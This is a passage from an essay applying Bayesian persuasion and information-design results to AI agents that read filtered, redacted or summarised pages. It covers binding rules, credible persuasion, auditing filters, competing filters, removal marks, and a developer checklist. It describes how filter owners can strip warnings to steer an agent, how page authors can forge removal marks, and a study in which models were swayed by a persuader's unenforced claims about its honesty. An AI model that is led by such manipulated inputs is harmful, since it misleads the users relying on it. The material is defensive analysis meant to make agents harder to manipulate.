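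Suppose an agent checks prescriptions, and a redactor has masked a patient's date of birth for privacy. Patients aged 65 or over need a lower dose. The note mentions retirement and two grandchildren, so the agent could guess that the patient is about 70. Writing that guess down may expose the patient, and a wrong guess may also harm them. Even a well-calibrated estimate isn't enough, because an 80% chance that the patient is 65 or over doesn't settle the dose. The agent should ask the clinic only whether the patient is 65 or over. Anyone who knows the dosing rule can still infer the patient's age group from the dose.

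The proposal fails where the decision depends on the hidden item. To adjust their confidence in Gray's guilt to account for the blank, a juror has to decide whose name it covers. The Court's alternatives in *Gray* included separate trials and separate juries, so that the people deciding about Gray would never hear the confession. The equivalent for an AI agent is to give the decision to another agent that hasn't seen the redacted passage.

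A seller reports that a package passed tests 4, 6 and 9 of a set of ten. Good packages pass each test with probability 2/3 and bad ones with probability 1/3, and half of all packages are good. If the agent thinks the seller is equally likely to have picked three tests at random or to have listed all the passes, its belief that the package is good is 0.51, as with the coin. The agent asks for the other seven results. Suppose one in ten sellers who picked at random would refuse, perhaps because the results contain customers' data, and nine in ten who listed only passes would. If the seller refuses, the agent's belief falls to 0.16 and it declines the package. It should tell the user that the seller withheld seven results. It shouldn't report them as failures, because it doesn't know that they are.

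An agent often can't tell which of these cases it is in, because a seller can forge a redactor's mark. The agent can settle this by asking the filter's owner whether the filter made the mark. If nobody can answer, the agent should adjust its confidence by averaging over the possible causes, and treat the missing text as possibly private.

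## What makes a filter trustworthy?

An agent that asks a filter's owner about a mark still has to decide whether to believe the answer, and that decision is safer if someone else can check it. Different results in information design rely on different assumptions about the sender, such as that it can't change its rule, that outsiders can see how often it sends each message, or that a rival can add what it left out. An outsider can check a filter for the same properties, though some of them protect the owner's influence more than the user.

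### Binding the owner to a rule

In the package example, an owner who removes three in seven warnings gets 60% of packages installed because the agent knows that the owner can't break this rule. Suppose the owner could instead read each page and then decide whether to remove its warning. If the agent installed packages whose pages had no warning, the owner would remove every warning. The agent can work this out, so it learns nothing from a clean page and declines every package.

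If the pages instead carry certificates for safe packages, even an owner who decides page by page leaves them all in place. But if pages carry both warnings and certificates, an owner bound to a rule does best by deleting all the certificates and three in seven warnings, so that safe pages look like the unsafe pages whose warnings were deleted.

| What the original pages carry | Bound owner: installed | Bound owner: agent's score | Unbound owner: installed | Unbound owner: agent's score |
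|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings on unsafe packages | 60% | 0.7 | 0% | 0.7 |
| Certificates on safe packages | 30% | 1.0 | 30% | 1.0 |
| Both | 60% | 0.7 | 30% | 1.0 |

If a self-interested owner chooses the rule, binding the owner to it never helps the agent here, and it leaves the agent 0.3 worse off when pages carry both. A binding rule helps the agent only if the rule is good, such as one that passes on every warning.

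Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested the effect of binding on people in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*. In its 2021 manuscript, 384 students played as senders and receivers. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

The sender first chose a reporting rule, which the receiver could see. The sender then learned the ball's colour and could secretly revise the rule. Depending on the group, the message came from the original rule with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, so this probability measures how tightly the rule bound the sender. Senders could lie about the colour in half the groups, while in the others they could only tell the truth or send a blank.

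The researchers measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect reasoner would make from the sender's messages. The correlation is 1 if the messages reveal the colour and 0 if they reveal nothing about it.

| | Bound 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth or blank, predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Truth or blank, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
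| Lies allowed, predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lies allowed, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

As the theory predicts, binding made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't. In the groups bound 80% of the time, the rules of senders who could lie fell from a score of 0.43 to 0.02 once those same senders could revise them, while the rules of senders who couldn't lie rose from 0.83 to 0.99.

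In the last column, senders who couldn't lie revealed far more than those who could, which contradicts the theory. It predicts that a fully bound sender will do equally well with or without lies, because a blank can serve the same purpose as a false "red". Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders act as if nothing bound them. They see this as a new reason to make misreporting difficult, which would favour cleaners that can only delete over summarisers that can also write. But the argument relies on senders making mistakes, which an owner may avoid by having a program search for the most profitable rule.

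The receivers noticed whether the rule was binding. When it applied only 20% of the time, a message that would have been strong evidence under the rule had little effect on their guesses. Language models may be less sensitive to this difference. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, the persuader describes its own rule, for example by telling a buyer to assume that it lies 80% of the time when a car is bad, but nothing forces it to follow that rule. In the paper's experiments, five models accepted DeepSeek-V3.1's proposals 98% of the time on average when it described its rule and spelled out the calculation, compared with 58% when it made a simpler appeal.

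If a persuader wants a "yes" whatever the truth is, its unenforced claims about its own honesty should carry no weight. The study didn't test a binding rule, so it can't show whether the models would have treated one differently. Still, if an owner's description of a filter is pasted into the agent's context, a developer shouldn't treat it as a commitment.

A commitment is better if outsiders can verify it. The owner can publish a hash of the filter's code, model and settings before any pages arrive. An auditor who holds an original page can later check the hash, run the same filter and compare the output.

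### Showing how the evidence came about

An owner sometimes doesn't need a binding promise if each piece of evidence comes with proof of how the owner produced it. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) study a sender who runs experiments in private and chooses which results to show the receiver. The sender can't forge a result or misdescribe the experiment behind it, but the receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender ran. A drug company that runs several trials and submits only some of them is in this position.

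Their construction also works for packages. Suppose the owner can scan a package a random number of times: once with probability ½, twice with probability ¼, three times with probability ⅛, and so on. The scan passes every safe package and 3 in 11 unsafe ones, with independent errors each time. The owner scans as often as possible and shows a single pass if there was one. An unsafe package then gets a pass with probability

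$$1-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(\tfrac12\right)^k\left(\tfrac{8}{11}\right)^k = \frac{3}{7}$$

The binding rule lets through exactly this share of unsafe packages without a warning, so the agent again installs 60% of packages. Taken at face value, a single pass would put the probability of safety at 0.61, but the agent lowers it to 0.5 because other scans may have been hidden. The owner has made each scan strict enough that the agent still installs the package after this adjustment.

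Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender can match the commitment payoff in this way under two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one experiment, and the receiver must have a response bad enough to deter the sender from departing from the plan. For an owner who only wants installations, the agent's refusal to install is enough of a deterrent. They also point to a related model by Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, which uses a stricter definition of equilibrium. In that model, the sender sometimes can't reach the commitment payoff.

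The result preserves the owner's influence and doesn't help the user, whose agent still scores 0.7. It does show that a certificate of origin can leave out the owner's selection among drafts. If an owner has a model draft several summaries and passes on the most favourable, a record of the model and prompt proves how the model wrote that summary, but not how many drafts the owner discarded. A complete log of the drafts would protect an agent that takes the chosen one at face value. The log wouldn't lower the most the owner can achieve with an agent that reasons correctly, because Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a sender who publicly chooses an experiment and can't forge the results does as well as one who has made a binding promise.

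### What counting can't reveal

Universities publish how many students got each grade, and rating agencies publish how many bonds got each rating, but outsiders rarely see how they chose a particular grade or rating. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies senders in this situation, and calls a rule for choosing messages credible if the sender can't gain by secretly departing from it while keeping the frequency of each message the same.

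Their main example has the same numbers as the package example, with a dealer's good and bad cars in place of safe and unsafe packages. The dealer promises to pass every good car and three in seven bad ones, so 60% of cars pass. But she also values the good cars that remain unsold, and she can keep them all by secretly failing them and passing the same number of extra bad cars instead. The pass rate stays at 60%, and she sells just as many cars. Buyers expect this, so they learn nothing from a pass and buy no cars.

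For the general test, write $v(\omega,d)$ for the sender's payoff when the receiver makes decision $d$ in state $\omega$. Take any list of cases that occur under the promised rule, where case $i$ pairs the state $\omega_i$ with the decision $d_i$. Suppose the sender gives each case the next one's decision, and gives the last case the first one's. The rule is credible if and only if no such exchange raises the sender's total payoff:

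$$\big[v(\omega_1,d_2)-v(\omega_1,d_1)\big]+\cdots+\big[v(\omega_n,d_1)-v(\omega_n,d_n)\big]\le 0.$$

With two cases, this is a simple swap.

| Sender | Payoff as promised | Payoff after a swap | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealer | Good car sold (2), bad car kept (0) | Good car kept (1), bad car sold (2) | No |
| School that prefers to place strong students | Strong student hired (2), weak one rejected (0) | Strong student rejected (0), weak one hired (1) | Yes |
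| Filter owner who earns on every installation | Safe package installed (1), unsafe one declined (0) | Safe package declined (0), unsafe one installed (1) | Yes |
| Filter owner who earns only on favoured vendors' packages | Favoured unsafe package declined (0), another vendor's installed (0) | Favoured unsafe package installed (1), another vendor's declined (0) | No |

Counting removals is enough to keep the owner honest if every package earns the same commission, because the owner then gains nothing from swaps, but it isn't enough if the commission depends on the vendor.

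Suppose a registry has 700 packages, 210 safe and 490 unsafe, and favoured vendors make three in seven of each kind. The owner announces that the filter removes three in seven warnings at random. In fact, it removes every warning about favoured vendors' packages and no others.

| Rule | Warnings removed | Favoured vendors' clean pages | Other vendors' clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 210 | 180, half of them for safe packages | 240, half of them for safe packages |
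| Actual | 210 | 300, 30% of them for safe packages | 120, all of them for safe packages |

Either way, the filter strips 30% of the pages. An agent that believes the announcement installs 420 packages and scores 0.7 under both rules, so its overall record doesn't reveal the change. But the favoured vendors get 300 installations instead of 180. An agent that knew the actual rule would install only the other vendors' clean packages and score 0.87, which is better than under the announced rule because it could use the vendor's name to decide which clean pages to trust.

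Sorting the filtered pages by vendor gives a first clue to which rule the filter follows. Under the announced rule, 120 of the favoured vendors' 300 pages should still carry a warning, and under the actual rule none do. But the favoured vendors could say that their packages are safe. An auditor can check this claim against the original pages. If the auditor picks five original pages with warnings from favoured vendors, the filter will have removed all five warnings. Under the announced rule, the chance of that would be $(3/7)^5$, or 1.4%.

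The auditor needs to pick the pages, since an owner who knew which ones to expect could treat them differently. The auditor also has to know which groups to compare, because an owner could just as well favour packages by language or by age. Lin and Liu's test suggests starting with what the owner earns money on and looking for swaps that would increase those earnings.

A filter that can only delete text can't make some swaps. The dealer's trick requires her to fail good cars, and the equivalent for a filter is adding a warning to a safe package's page, which requires writing. Checking that a filter only deletes is easy, since every line of its output must appear in the original.

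A filter's owner can also suffer when nobody can audit them. Lin and Liu show that in a market where sellers know more than buyers about quality, a seller who could commit to a disclosure policy would reveal everything, because this would allow every worthwhile sale. But if buyers see only how often each message is sent, the seller can't credibly reveal anything useful.

### Restricting what a filter may pass on

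Someone who distrusts a filter's owner might try to limit the owner's choices, as a regulator does by prescribing a testing procedure. *Delegated Information Provision* (Bilotta, Carnehl and Preusser, 2026) analyses this for a designer who values information and an experimenter who wants to persuade. The designer sets a ceiling on what the experimenter may reveal, and the experimenter can make any report less informative than the ceiling allows.

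Such a ceiling can't force the experimenter to reveal more. If it allows everything the experimenter would have revealed and more, the experimenter blurs the report back to its preferred version. If it allows strictly less, the agent only loses. The ceiling helps the agent only if it forbids some detail the experimenter would have given and thereby makes blurring other details less attractive.

Suppose package quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and users' demands cluster around 0.5. An unrestricted owner reveals the exact quality of the worst quarter of packages and says only that the rest are better, as in Kolotilin and colleagues' upper censorship. Under the best ceiling in Bilotta and colleagues' example, the user learns only whether the quality is above or below a third. In the table, a user's gain is the quality of an installed package minus the quality the user demands,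 averaged over all cases, with declined packages counted as zero. These figures follow from the paper's formulas.

| What users learn | User's average gain | Packages installed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.094 | 50.0% |
| What an unrestricted owner reveals | 0.127 | 52.6% |
| Whether quality is above or below a third | 0.133 | 51.9% |
| Exact quality | 0.150 | 50.0% |

The ceiling works because of the packages between a quarter and a third. An unrestricted owner groups these with the best packages so that more of them get installed. Under the ceiling, the filter can't separate them from the worst packages, so adding them to the top group would mean adding the worst ones too, which would lower the group's average too much to be worthwhile. Users lose detail about bad packages, which few would install anyway, and learn more about the good ones.

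Bilotta and colleagues prove that some restriction of this kind always helps when users' demands have a single peak and an unrestricted owner would reveal something. Merging a narrow band of qualities around the owner's cutoff loses almost nothing, because the packages in that band are nearly alike. The improvement, however, applies to the whole top group.

But a ceiling doesn't help if the owner knows exactly what the agent requires. In the original package example, the agent installs the package once its belief reaches 0.5, so the owner has no reason to raise it higher. The agent instead needs a floor, which is text the filter must pass on, such as the pinned rules that bypass compaction. Bilotta and colleagues' model doesn't allow floors, because the experimenter can always blur the signal. In practice, a floor works only if somebody can compare the filter's output with the original.

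### Adding another filter

A developer could also give the agent a second filter's version of the page. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that, in general, competition between senders doesn't predictably increase or reduce the information they reveal. The paper identifies the condition under which competing senders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever their interests. Each sender must be able to bring about any more informative outcome on its own, whatever the others do. A sender can then add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away, so an outcome won't last if any sender would gain by revealing more.

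Suppose the second filter reads the original pages and its owner insures users against unsafe packages. The insurer gains by passing on every warning that the commission-earning owner removes, so the agent learns which packages are safe.

If both owners earn commissions, an agent that reads both filtered versions learns no more than it did when there was only one filter. Each owner can have its filter remove about 65% of warnings, independently of the other, so that both filters remove the same warning three times in seven.

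Position and method matter even when the owners are honest. Suppose two cleaners each delete 20% of warnings by mistake.

| Arrangement | Warnings lost |
|---|---|
| One cleaner | 20% |
| Both read the original, with independent errors | 4% |
| Both read the original and use the same cue | 20% |
| The second cleans the first one's output, with independent errors | 36% |

A cleaner that works on another cleaner's output can't restore anything unless it has some other source, such as a list of known malware.

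In some communication games, adding senders can leave the receiver worse off, according to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*. This could happen, for example, if each sender relies on the other. Suppose two senders each gain 2 if the agent gets a warning, and either can pay 1 to have it checked and passed on. A single sender would always pay. With two, there is an equilibrium in which each pays only half the time, hoping the other will, so a quarter of the warnings never reach the agent.

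### What the filter should leave behind

Suppose, as before, that half of the safe packages' pages carry a harmless notice and that the filter removes these notices along with all the warnings. A good mark would help the agent tell a removed notice from a removed warning, but marks can also leak private information. Suppose a redactor removes health notes from 10 of 100 customer files and home addresses from 30 others, and a curious reader knows these numbers.

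| What replaces the text | Package agent's score | Reader's probability of a health note, for a file that had one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 10% |
| A bare "[removed]" | 0.85 | 25% |
| A mark with an exact reason | 1.00 | 100% |
| A bare mark, with the original available on request | 1.00, minus the cost of asking | 25%, or 100% for a reader who obtains the original |

An exact reason is the best choice for packages, where nobody needs to hide that a warning exists, and the worst for customer files, where the existence of a health note is itself private. Reason codes can be more precise for some content than for other content. "[Personal information removed]" covers both health notes and addresses, so in this example it reveals no more than a bare mark would. On a package page, though, the agent could still infer from it that the missing text wasn't a security warning.

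Access on request lets the owner control and record who sees the original. The agent still needs a mark to know when to ask. Of the 85 marked package pages, 15 belong to safe packages, so opening the original raises the agent's expected score on a marked page by 0.18. If asking lowers the score by more than that, the agent should decline the package without asking.

To stop page authors from forging removal marks, the filter can send its reason codes in a separate field that the page's text can't alter. The program that runs the agent can then ignore any "[removed]" in the text itself.

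### A test for a filter

These questions are for a developer deciding whether an agent should rely on a filter. Access to the original pages matters most because nobody can answer most of the other questions without it.

1. Can an outsider confirm that the owner fixed the rule before the page arrived? Kamenica and Gentzkow's result assumes a binding rule. When a language model does the filtering, a fixed prompt doesn't pin the rule down, so the owner should also publish measured deletion rates for the kinds of text that matter.

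2. Does the agent use what it knows about the rule? The theory's limit on persuasion assumes an agent that updates by Bayes' rule. The order of evidence swayed GPT-5's verdicts in Cheng and colleagues' trials, and Min and colleagues' smaller models often treated partial records as complete. The developer therefore has to test the agent on filtered pages, with and without a description of the filter.

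3. Can an auditor choose original pages and compare removals across groups? Lin and Liu show why totals aren't enough. Their sender departs from the rule for profit, which tells the auditor where to look. A language model can pick up a bias in training that earns nobody anything, so the auditor should also sample groups in which the owner has no stake.

4. Is there text that the filter must pass on? Bilotta and colleagues show that permission to reveal more isn't enough. In their model, a report matters only through the average quality it implies. A language model also depends on context, and a warning that survives without its heading can mislead it, so the requirement should cover the surrounding text too.

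5. Does another filter read the original, using a different cue and under an owner with different interests? Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition requires that each sender be able to add whatever the others leave out. Two filters built on the same language model may overlook the same sentences, however much their owners' interests differ.

6. Does the agent get a mark that page authors can't forge, with as much detail as privacy allows? An informed agent draws the right conclusion from a mark. Markers helped the models in *AbsenceBench* find missing lines, but that test didn't ask them to decide anything. The developer should check that a mark changes what the agent does as well as what it writes about the page.
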